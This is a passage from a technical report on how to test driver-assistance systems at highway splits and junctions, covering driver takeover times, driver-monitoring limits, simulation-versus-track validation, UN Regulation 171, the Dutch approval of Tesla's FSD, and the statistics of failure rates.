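A car that goes straight where its lane curves with a radius of R metres is about d²/(2R) metres off its path after d metres, as calculated for the Y split. At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) on a curve with a 400-metre radius, the car is 1 metre off after 28 metres, or 0.9 seconds.

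The driver has to act sooner than that, because the car keeps drifting outwards for a time after the driver starts to correct it. If the driver steers twice as sharply as the curve requires, which is already a hard swerve at this speed, the drift takes as long to stop as it took to build up, and the car ends up twice as far out as it was when the driver acted. To stay within 1 metre, the driver must therefore act when the car is half a metre off, about 0.6 seconds after the curve begins.

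Many ramps instead begin with a transition in which the curve tightens gradually. The car is then d³/(6RL) metres off, where L is the length of the transition. With a 60-metre transition, the car takes 1.7 seconds to drift 1 metre, and the driver has about 1.5 seconds to act. Some of this extra time is hard to use, because after the first second the car is only 21 centimetres off, about as much as the cars in the Florida recordings wandered on easy roads.

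The same reasoning works for junctions. The times below assume that the driver steers or brakes hard at once.

| Failure | Assumptions | Latest moment to act |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight where the lane curves | 70 mph, 400-metre radius, at most 1 metre off | 0.6 s after the curve begins |
| The same, on a gradual curve | 60-metre transition | 1.5 s after the curve begins |
| Sets off on a red light | Accelerates at 2 m/s², must stop within 5 metres | 2.0 s after the car moves |
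| Does not slow for a red light | 45 mph, normal braking at 3 m/s², hard braking at 8 m/s² | 2.1 s after normal braking should have begun |

The last failure is hard to catch because the driver has to notice that the car has not braked. At first, a car that will brake late looks the same as one that will not brake at all. A driver who waits one second to see whether it will brake has used half the time available to step in.

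### How quickly drivers respond

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports that drivers in laboratory studies take roughly one to two seconds to respond to an unannounced steering failure when the need to steer is urgent and obvious. Steadying the car can take considerably longer. Given these times, an attentive driver has a fair chance of catching either red-light failure. Hardly anyone would keep the car within 1 metre on the sudden curve, and slower drivers would fail to do so on the gradual curve.

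Some reported takeover times are much longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which they ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Those takeovers were not urgent, so the long times are weak evidence of how quickly a driver would take over when the car is heading for a barrier.

Some drivers gain time by anticipating. A driver with both hands on the wheel may feel that it is not turning, and one who knows the split may take over before reaching it, as some Tesla users whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed did elsewhere. A tester should not count on this, since a driver new to the road cannot anticipate the split.

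Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. About two-thirds of the clips came from cars running the maker's system, and the rest from cars controlled by openpilot. They studied 6,206 of the clips in detail. In 65.6% of cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver began before the system switched off. Measuring takeover time from when the system switches off would therefore miss the beginning of most of these responses.

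The danger often grew after the driver took control. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A test that ends as soon as the driver touches a control would count many of these takeovers as finished while the gap was still shrinking.

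Wang and Zhou wanted to study car-following, so they left out takeovers that led straight into a turn, a lane change or a stop at a red light. This limits the dataset's use for studying complex layouts. The dataset also contains only takeovers, so it can't show how often drivers failed to respond at all.

### Hazards that drivers could have seen

The largest public collection of late responses comes from EA22002, NHTSA's Autopilot investigation. For 109 of the frontal crashes it analysed in detail, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

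| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

More than half of the drivers had at least five seconds to respond, but most responded late or not at all. Among 135 incidents with usable records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% did not steer or steered less than a second before it. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for driver engagement at the time, which NHTSA took as evidence that the requirements were too weak.

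These crashes mostly involved something in the road, such as a stopped vehicle, that was visible before the car did anything wrong. At a highway split, there may be nothing unusual to see until the car steers the wrong way or fails to steer, so the figures don't show that drivers usually get five seconds there. They are good evidence that Autopilot let drivers stop watching. But we can learn little from them about whether a driver who was watching could have corrected a sudden error, and nothing about the drivers who took over in time, because the file includes only crashes.

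Another 111 crashes in EA22002 are more directly relevant to steering errors. In these, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA analysed 55 of them in detail and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver's steering overrode Autosteer.

Tesla's Autopilot resisted the driver's attempts to steer, then switched off lane centring if the driver pushed hard enough. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered and resumed it automatically afterwards. Ford's BlueCruise also lets the driver make small corrections within the lane. Where the road splits, a worried driver may well nudge the wheel, so a tester should check what the car does after a small correction as well as after a full takeover.

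### What videos of smaller errors show

Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, looked for errors too minor to appear in crash records. They searched videos that drivers had posted on American and Chinese platforms and kept 277 clips filmed from the driver's position.

| Type of error | Clips |
|---|---|
| Risky lane change, turn or choice of route, for example at a fork | 118 |
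| Unstable lane keeping | 85 |
| Late or sharp braking for an obstacle | 55 |
| Traffic violation, such as running a red light | 19 |

The cars often sounded an alert when they had trouble keeping their lane. Xiang and colleagues found that the systems didn't consistently warn about or correct route errors, lane-change errors and traffic violations, so the driver had to notice them. This finding fits the complaints in PE25012 about missing warnings, and it isn't limited to Tesla. As with the level-crossing videos, the counts can't give a failure rate.

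The study also claims that two-thirds of drivers failed to recognise the risk beforehand. These were licensed drivers recruited online, not the drivers in the videos. The team paid them 50 cents to watch one clip, which stopped 0.4 seconds before the error. Viewers expected an incident in 61 of 189 responses, just under a third.

Viewers could not look around or feel the car move, which made the task harder than real supervision, but they knew to look for danger, which made it easier. Some of the errors may also have shown no sign until the last 0.4 seconds, in which case even a perfectly attentive driver would have missed them. The result justifies testing whether people can see these errors coming, but it is a poor estimate of how many drivers do.

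Xiang and colleagues call the systems Level 3, but they describe a driver who has to monitor the car, as at Level 2, and the companies they name include Tesla. For a Level 2 test, this mislabelling matters little in the video analysis but more in the survey, because the survey instructions also told viewers that the car was at Level 3.

### What driver monitoring can and cannot do

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. Older systems, like the one in the Key Largo car, sense only the driver's hands on the wheel. Newer ones use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes.

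Two fatal crashes in 2024 showed the limits of one such camera system. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither driver braked or steered. The system alerted drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. According to the NTSB, a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds reset the timer.

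The San Antonio driver spent the last five seconds switching between the central screen and the road:

| Looking at | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. Each glance reset the timer but was too short for him to recognise a stopped car. The system alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

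In Philadelphia, the camera system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen. She was impaired by alcohol and was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB put another person in the same position in a similar car and found that the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

KVIA reported that Ford emphasised that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of the design, because the monitoring worked as Ford had built it to. Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending when the NTSB announced its findings.

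Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, sets stricter criteria for its top rating. A car must respond when the driver looks away once for more than three seconds, and also when repeated glances away add up to 10 seconds within 30. A look at the road resets that count only if it lasts two seconds. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the 10-second limit unless he had looked at the road for two seconds between glances. It is less certain that another alert would have changed his behaviour, since he went back to the screen within seconds of the last one.

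Even the stricter criteria cannot solve the problem of sudden errors. Three seconds is longer than any of the times in the table of failures above, and a car at 70 mph travels 94 metres in that time. A driver could satisfy Euro NCAP's limit and still miss the whole event at a split. Monitoring does reduce long periods of inattention, which were common to the crashes in EA22002 and the two Ford crashes. An investigation that NHTSA opened in September 2026 may concern the same problem in another product. According to Lambert (2026), *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, it covers five crashes in which cars using openpilot hit stopped vehicles, killing three people.

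### Warnings that come too late

The car can also give the driver more time by warning of a problem. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD does this early enough in glare, fog and airborne dust. The investigation, EA26002, began with nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency is examining six more. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla has since changed the software that detects poor visibility. By the company's own analysis, the change might have affected three of the nine crashes.

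None of this is specific to road layout, but glare also matters where a road splits. A warning there has to come before the curve begins, because even an accurate alert may be useless if it comes as the car leaves its lane.

Anyone designing a test of such warnings can borrow from NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter that asks Tesla for four separate intervals:

- from the moment the glare or fog comes into view until the system recognises it;
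- from recognition until the system decides to stay on or switch off;
- from first detection until the alert;
- from the alert until the system switches off.

A single figure for "warning time" would not show which of these is too long. The letter also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking out of the window takes longer to notice a silent yellow message, so a tester should measure the time until the driver responds as well as the time until the car displays the alert.

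### Designing a takeover test

Most takeover experiments use simulators, where researchers can make a failure as severe as they like. The experiment by Mole and colleagues is a useful model for splits because it imitates a car that has started to follow the wrong marking. Participants supervised a simulated car on a bend with an 80-metre radius. At some point in each 15-second trial, the steering became slightly wrong, with no alert, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel, then steered.

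Mole and colleagues described each failure by the time the car would take to reach the edge if nobody acted. They then measured how much of that time was left when the driver took over. If a failure leaves 4.7 seconds and the driver takes over with 3.2 seconds left, the response took 1.5 seconds. The remaining time is more useful than the response time, because a 1.5-second response can be comfortable or fatal depending on how much time the failure leaves.

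Drivers responded more slowly when the failure was milder, so a tester can't reuse a response time measured on a sharp bend for a gentle one. In some trials, Mole and colleagues also had participants listen for particular letters in a stream of speech. This occupied their minds but left their eyes on the road, so a gaze camera would not detect it.

The type of response can also change with the situation. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study of Level 3 driving, drivers accelerated in more than half of their responses when the car ahead kept a steady speed. In critical situations, they braked in more than 55% of responses, but some drivers still pressed the accelerator. A test that records only the moment of takeover would count pressing the accelerator as a success.

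The main weakness of these experiments is that participants expect trouble. Every trial in Mole and colleagues' study contained a failure, although some were too small to matter, and participants had instructions to keep the car on the road. The team mixed six repetitions of four standard failures with 24 others that each appeared once. This made it harder to predict which failure was coming, but participants could still expect one. A commuter who has passed the same split safely 200 times has much less reason to expect a failure, so laboratory times are probably close to the best that drivers can do.

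Track tests add real motion and a real steering wheel. A tester can paint a split on a wide, empty surface, put soft markers where the barrier would be, and have a second person with their own brake and steering ready to intervene. In some test designs, a hidden person stands in for the automation and produces the error on cue. According to Wang and Zhou, such studies have remained small and scripted. Participants also know they are on a test track and that nobody will let them be hurt.

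One way to make a system error less expected is to give each person a long, uneventful drive and then a single error. This is expensive because each participant yields only one useful result. If 30 people all correct the error, the share of drivers who would fail could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that at least 95% of drivers would succeed takes 59 people who all correct it. Recruitment also matters, because a maker that used its own test drivers would get misleadingly good results. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how it recruited the people in its reaction-time studies.

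For the Y split, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. In simulation, make the car go straight on at the curve, and have a simulated driver respond after 0.5 seconds, 1 second, 1.5 seconds and so on. The longest delay that still keeps the car out of danger is the time available.
2. Measure how real drivers respond to the same failure in a driving simulator, starting the clock when the error begins. Keep the whole range of times, since the average hides the slow responses that cause crashes.
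3. Continue each run for at least five seconds after the takeover, to see whether the driver steadies the car or swerves into the next lane.
4. Repeat the test with a small steering correction, and check whether the driver knows who is steering afterwards.
5. Repeat it with the driver looking away for as long as the monitoring system allows without an alert.

If most drivers are too slow even when they are watching, better monitoring will not help, and the maker has to change what the car does. Slowing from 70 to 50 mph before the 400-metre curve raises the time the driver has to step in from 0.6 to about 1.1 seconds, with equally hard steering. That is still short, so the car would also have to warn the driver before the curve or keep the system off there.

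## Checking simulation on tracks and roads, and the tests regulators require

A simulator can hide a failure because it is easier than the real road, or it can produce a failure that no real car would have. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these false confidence and false alarms. Of the 235 studies it reviewed, only 61 combined different kinds of measure, such as what the sensors detect, how the car moves and whether it crashes. A study of images alone can show that a simulated road looks right, but not that the car makes the same mistakes on it as on the real one.

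### Matching a simulator to one road

To validate a simulator for the Y split, a tester runs the same tests in simulation and on a track. It helps to compare one thing at a time, because two errors can cancel each other out:

1. Have a person drive through the split, record the steering, braking and acceleration, and replay them in the simulator. The two paths should match.
2. Give the lane-detection software a real image and a simulated image from the same spot. Compare where it places each line, and how far ahead it first detects the line.
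3. Measure the delay between a change in the image and the steering response. At 30 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second takes the car 3 metres further.
4. Run the whole system several times in both settings, and compare the paths and outcomes.

The differences between simulated and real paths determine how far to trust a simulated result. Suppose they differ by up to 0.3 metres. A pass at the Y split requires 0.2 metres between tyre and line, so a simulated run needs at least 0.5 metres to be a clear pass. A simulated run that crosses the line by more than 0.3 metres is a clear failure, and any result in between needs a track test.

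The tester should then write down the conditions in which the match holds, for example "dry road, 20 to 27.5 metres per second, radius of at least 300 metres, line contrast of at least 50%". A good match on fresh paint is not evidence of a good match on worn paint in low sun.

The measuring equipment also needs checking. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which compares virtual and physical self-driving cars, separately tests whether position estimates from camera images are accurate enough to measure how far a real car is from its path.

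### How many simulated failures recur

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran matched tests at one junction. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. A Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving system, turned right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. In simulation, 2% of 1,294 tests were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

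The team chose seven of these tests and ran them 23 times on the track with a dummy:

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision. With only eight runs, the true share of simulated failures that recur could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

Simulation rated 98% of the tests safe, so if 6.7% of those were actually unsafe, they would account for about five in six real failures. That share is too high, because the team deliberately chose some safe-rated tests that were close to failing, and the one that proved unsafe on the track was among them. Even so, the estimate shows why testers should take some simulated passes to the track as well as the failures.

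Individual runs varied widely. In the surprise case, the closest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. In another test, the distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five track runs.

When the team fed the measured track conditions back into the simulator, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator modeled a slight uphill slope inaccurately. An error like this matters more on a ramp, where the slope is steeper and the car has less room.

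The study used one junction, one manoeuvre and software from 2019. It is good evidence that a simulator can help choose track tests, but its percentages do not apply to highway splits.

### What tracks and supervised road tests add

A track test uses the real car, with its own cameras, computer, tyres and steering, and nobody gets hurt if it fails. But track testing is slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up, then another half-day for around 25 runs. The 25 tests of the Y split would take about as much work, or more if someone had to repaint the lines between runs.

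Tracks also tend to be too tidy. The part of GoMentum that the team used had mostly flat roads, fresh surfaces, clear markings and speeds below 30 mph. Reproducing the Mountain View crash there would require changing the markings and driving more than twice as fast.

Multi-level interchanges are even harder to reproduce on a test track. A road that crosses over another must rise roughly 6 metres, which takes 120 metres at a 5% slope. A car accelerating from a standstill at 2 metres per second squared needs another 225 metres to reach 30 metres per second. The track's owner would have to build a bridge and several long ramps, and would still have only one set of curves.

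A tester can paint the split on flat ground instead. This reproduces the lines and the curve, but not the slope, a crest that hides the road ahead, or a second road directly below that could confuse satellite positioning. Another option is vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which a real car drives on an empty surface while its computer receives simulated surroundings. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared this with software simulation, mixed reality and fully real tests, but used a small-scale car indoors, so the results may not carry over to full-size cars.

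Supervised tests on public roads expose the software to real interchanges, worn paint and unpredictable traffic. They are too slow to measure rare outcomes, since showing with statistical confidence that a system matches the human fatality rate would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. Testers should count passes through each layout as well as distance, because a car can cover thousands of kilometres without meeting a left-hand exit. When the safety driver intervenes, the test can't show what would have happened otherwise. To estimate that, a tester can recreate the moment of takeover in simulation and let the software continue.

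### Shadow testing

In shadow testing, new software runs silently in customers' cars. It uses the camera images to compute what it would do, while a person or an older version of the software drives. Tesla's car in the Key Largo crash was running detection software this way. The maker can collect, at little risk, cases from a huge number of junctions where the new software would have acted differently from the driver.

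Comparing the driver's actions with what the new software would have done works well when a single decision is wrong. The disagreement is obvious if the driver waits at a red light when the software would have set off, or turns left from a turn-only lane when the software plans to go straight.

Shadow mode can't show how the software's steering errors would build up, because the driver controls the car. Suppose the software would steer one degree too far left at a split. At 30 metres per second, the car would move sideways by about half a metre per second and cross the lane line after 1.6 seconds. In shadow mode, the driver keeps the car in the lane, so the next image again shows a well-centred car. The maker's records therefore contain a series of small disagreements between software and driver, but no lane departure.

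Gao and colleagues found the same weakness in tests on recorded images. A maker should therefore use shadow testing to find difficult places, then run the software through simulations of those places in which its errors can build up.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of car before the maker can sell it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the rules for Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. Approval under the original text has four parts.

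The first is documentation, in which the maker describes the system's limits, explains how it handles faults, and analyses situations where it could misunderstand the road even without a fault. If the system can't detect one of its own limits, the maker must justify why it is still safe. The maker also declares what the system can do, and must have evidence that it succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests.

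Track tests then check those declarations. For lane keeping, the car drives round a curve at 80–90% of the maker's declared maximum sideways acceleration, and again above that maximum. Further runs include an S-bend and, where relevant, a road with only one lane marking. Tests of city systems include pedestrians, cyclists and other cars crossing the car's path at a junction.

The authority or its technical service also carries out or witnesses a drive in real traffic in at least one country. After approval, the maker must report crashes that cause an injury needing medical help or set off an airbag, if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. The equivalent period in the United States is 30 seconds. The maker must also report, at least once a year, the distance driven and how often the system switched itself off.

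The wording of each requirement matters. "Shall" means always. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances that make success impossible or inappropriate, and "shall be designed to" means that the authority mainly assesses the design. Much of what the regulation requires at complex layouts is in the two weaker forms:

| Layout | Requirement in the original text | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Highway merge | Detect that the lane joins another | Aim to |
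| Traffic lights and stop signs | Respond to those that apply to the car's own lane | Designed to |
| Turn across other traffic | Respond appropriately, for example by giving way | Designed to |
| Roundabout | Respect right of way | Aim to |
| Lane ending or level crossing | Declare whether the system responds or gives an early warning | Declaration |

The form for that declaration includes the option that the system "will not be able to respond". A maker can therefore tell the authority that its system does not handle level crossings, and this does not count as failing a test. The track scenarios on the form do not include a highway split.

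The number of runs is also small. The authority runs each basic test twice, and a third time if one run fails, and the car passes if two runs succeed. A car that fails one run in five has a 90% chance of passing each test, so the maker's own evidence and any extra runs the authority orders are important.

The regulation's original text left blank the sections on manoeuvres that the system starts itself and on hands-off driving, but later versions address both. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft of the next version, the 02 series, and sent it for a vote in June. Norway's delegate welcomed its better driver monitoring but warned that the draft could bring Level 2 too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

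### The United States, China and Euro NCAP

American makers certify their own cars, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks them afterwards. No federal safety standard is specific to Level 2, so a maker can release a system without first showing NHTSA how it behaves at a highway split. The later checks include investigations of FSD at junctions and in poor visibility. NHTSA opened the visibility case in October 2024 and took 17 months to move it to the second stage. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of incidents, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

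The American approach can use evidence from far more driving than any approval test, but customers and other road users bear the risk while that evidence accumulates.

China is introducing a mandatory standard for what it calls combined driver assistance. In January its delegate told the UN working party that China was still developing it and was following Regulation 171 closely. The delegate also asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough. The head of the task force did not answer that question, replying that new versions added uses and were not meant to correct safety problems.

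Euro NCAP's assisted-driving rating informs buyers and cannot stop a sale, but it can be stricter than the law. Regulation 171 requires a warning after the driver has looked away for five seconds, and a look back at the road can count after 0.2 seconds. The Ford system that failed to keep the San Antonio driver attentive used the same figures. The regulation also requires makers to address repeated short glances, but sets no numerical limit. Euro NCAP's top rating sets one, and allows less time for a single look away.

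### The Dutch review of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) after examining it for more than 18 months. Tesla relied partly on Regulation 171 and partly on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. According to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, Article 39 allows technology that does not fit existing rules if the maker shows that it is at least as safe. Ford used the same route for hands-free BlueCruise on motorways.

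Tesla's programme covered 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 track scenarios, according to Electrek. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs itself, on tracks and public roads, including busy city streets. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

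The numbers are large, but RDW's account does not break them down by road layout. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. Outsiders therefore can't check how many runs involved a motorway split or a level crossing.

RDW compared test cars running FSD with recent Teslas that did not have it. If trained staff supervised the test cars while ordinary owners drove the others, the comparison would favour FSD. RDW also softened its conclusion about the system, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June.

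The change came during a dispute over Tesla's figures. Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. In *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, Gore-Langton (2026) reported that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Both sides could be partly right, because RDW says its safety comparison used European data that it had validated.

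RDW requires monthly reports instead of the usual yearly ones. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At 95% confidence, this means fewer than one such incident per 8 million kilometres. RDW does not define "relevant", and an error the driver corrects in time may not count. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group that opposes the approval, cites a reported lane error across a solid line on Dutch roads. ETSC also points out that Europe has no counterpart to the NTSB to investigate such cases.

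Other countries could accept the Dutch approval or wait for an EU vote. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted it by 12 June, according to ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026). Vimal (2026) reported in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software* that Sweden's transport administration urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits.

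In November, RDW approved a change that cut the margin above the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The change falls short of Sweden's demand, but it can reduce sideways acceleration on ramps. If the car doesn't slow down for the bend, a curve that needs a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared at the speed limit needs 2.4 at 10% above it and 4.5 at 50% above it.

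RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. If the states approve it, the European Commission would have to propose matching changes to Regulation 171, which would affect other makers too, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*.

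RDW says that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable, so the Dutch approval and the American complaints are weak evidence about each other.

### Which failures the tests would have caught

The judgements in this table come from analysing what each test contains, not from running the tests on the cars involved.

| Failure | Test most likely to catch it | How it could still slip through |
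|---|---|---|
| Following the wrong line into a gore area | Track test of a painted split, with one line worn | Regulation 171's listed track scenarios include no split |
| Running wide on a tight ramp | Regulation 171's curve test | The real ramp is tighter or steeper than the test curve |
| Lane centring that switches off at a merge | Supervised road test | The route has too few merges |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane | Shadow testing, or a road test with planned turns | The junction tests focus on collisions, so an illegal movement on an empty road may pass |
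| Setting off on a red light | Shadow testing | The error depends on one junction's signals or map |
| Hitting a truck that crosses a highway | Regulation 171's crossing-vehicle test | A maker declares the system for motorways only, but it also runs on other roads |
| Driving onto a level crossing | Track test with working lights and a gate | The maker declares that the system does not respond to crossings |

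Failures tied to one place, like those in Joppa, are the hardest for an approval authority to find. Suppose a car sets off on red at one in every 1,000 signals. If 50 of an authority's 1,000 test runs include a red light, the chance of seeing the error is about 5%. Shadow testing could cover millions of red lights, but only the maker has the data, so an authority would have to ask the maker for the disagreements at each junction.

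A wrong path at a split is easier to test for. Adding one right-hand and one left-hand exit to the track programme, each with uneven lane markings, would cover the kind of layout where Autopilot failed in Mountain View.

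## Deciding whether and where to release, and checking fixes

Tests at the Y split can show how often a car takes the wrong path and how often drivers correct it. Before deciding on release, a maker also needs to know how often customers will drive through such a split and how often an uncorrected error there ends in a crash.

### From failure rates to a decision

The maker starts by listing every layout failure that it knows from complaints, crash reports, simulation and track tests. For each one, it can estimate the number of crashes a year as

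C = N × a × p × m × h

where N is the number of cars, a is how often each car passes that layout in a year, p is the system's failure rate per pass, m is the chance that the driver doesn't correct the failure in time, and h is the chance that an uncorrected failure ends in a crash. The table applies this to a fleet of 100,000 cars, with invented numbers.

| Layout | Passes per car per year | System fails | Driver misses it | Then crashes | Crashes per year |
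|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand exit, fresh lines | 3,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 50% | 30 |
| Left-hand exit, one worn line | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 200 |
| Turn-only lane | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2% | 1% | 10 |
| Level crossing with lights | 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 5% | 10% | 10 |

Left-hand exits make up 0.5% of the passes in this example but 80% of the crashes. If the car can recognise these exits in advance, the maker can release the system and keep it switched off there. If it can't, or if the failure could happen at any exit, the maker should not release the system until engineers have fixed the failure.

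The decision should take into account the severity of crashes and illegal driving that hurts nobody, as well as the number of crashes. Turn-only lanes and level crossings cause ten crashes each here, but a collision with a train is likely to be far worse, so a maker could reasonably set a stricter limit for crossings. The turn-only lanes also produce 1,000 uncorrected failures a year, most of them illegal even though nobody gets hurt.

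A driver's chance of missing a failure also depends on the failure rate. A driver who corrects the car every week expects errors, while one who has seen none for three years probably does not. Halving the failure rate may therefore reduce crashes by less than half. For the same reason, a maker should not reuse takeover results from an older, less reliable version.

### How many clean passes are enough

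If a car fails on a share p of its passes, the chance of n passes in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below p with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean passes to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 passes without a failure, which would take 250 hours of simulated driving at 30 seconds each, or 5,000 hours on a track at ten minutes each. With one failure, the tester needs about 47,000 passes to support the same claim, and with two failures about 63,000. The tester has to choose the number of passes in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes them less reliable.

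A car's failure rate needs to be well below the limit for the car to have a good chance of passing the test. A car that fails once in 100,000 passes still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulated runs needed.

A system can pass its tests without a failure and still fail many times a year in a large fleet. Suppose the car makes 30,000 passes through highway splits without an error, and all 59 drivers in a takeover test correct the error they face. With 95% confidence in each estimate, the car's error rate is below 1 in 10,000 passes and the drivers' miss rate is below 5%. Together, these limits allow up to one uncorrected failure in 200,000 passes. If 100,000 cars each pass ten splits a day, that is up to about 1,800 uncorrected failures a year. Confidence in the combined limit could be as low as 90%, because either estimate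 could be wrong.

### Why repeated runs at one junction count for less

The calculation assumes the passes are independent, but passes through the same junction share its markings, signals and map data. A car that handles one junction correctly will probably do so again, so the thousandth pass there adds little information about other junctions.

A standard correction estimates how many independent passes a test is worth:

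effective passes = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of passes at each junction, and ρ is the correlation between results at the same junction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose a tester makes 300 passes at each of 100 junctions and ρ is 0.1. The 30,000 passes are then equivalent to about 970 independent ones, which supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 320. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 100. Testing new junctions is therefore more useful than adding passes at old ones, although each junction still needs enough passes to reveal an occasional failure.

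For example, Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence for the company's European application, includes results from 611 drives between June and November 2025 on six fixed routes, each in a different European city. A pass through a layout counted as a failure if the safety driver had to step in to keep the car safe or legal.

| Layout | Passes | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 73,230 | 572 | 1 in 128 |
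| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 1 in 40 |
| Roundabouts | 6,974 | 74 | 1 in 94 |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 1 in 14 |
| Highway exits | 861 | 51 | 1 in 17 |
| Highway entries | 829 | 2 | 1 in 415 |
| All 24 categories | 233,021 | 2,267 | 1 in 103 |

Tesla correctly reports an overall pass rate above 99%, but this rate barely depends on how the car performs at exits. If the car had failed all 861 exit attempts, the overall rate would have fallen only from 99.0% to 98.7%. The drives included an average of 1.4 exits each, so the 861 passes probably cover only a few different exits. Tesla's confidence intervals treat these passes as independent.

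The results do not show that FSD is dangerous at exits. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical, chose routes with many difficult features, and did not train the software on them. But even if the 861 passes were independent, the lack of safety-critical failures would only support a rate below about 1 in 290 passes. Tesla also doesn't explain what went wrong at the exits, and a late lane change would count the same as steering towards a barrier.

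### The dispute over Tesla's crash rates

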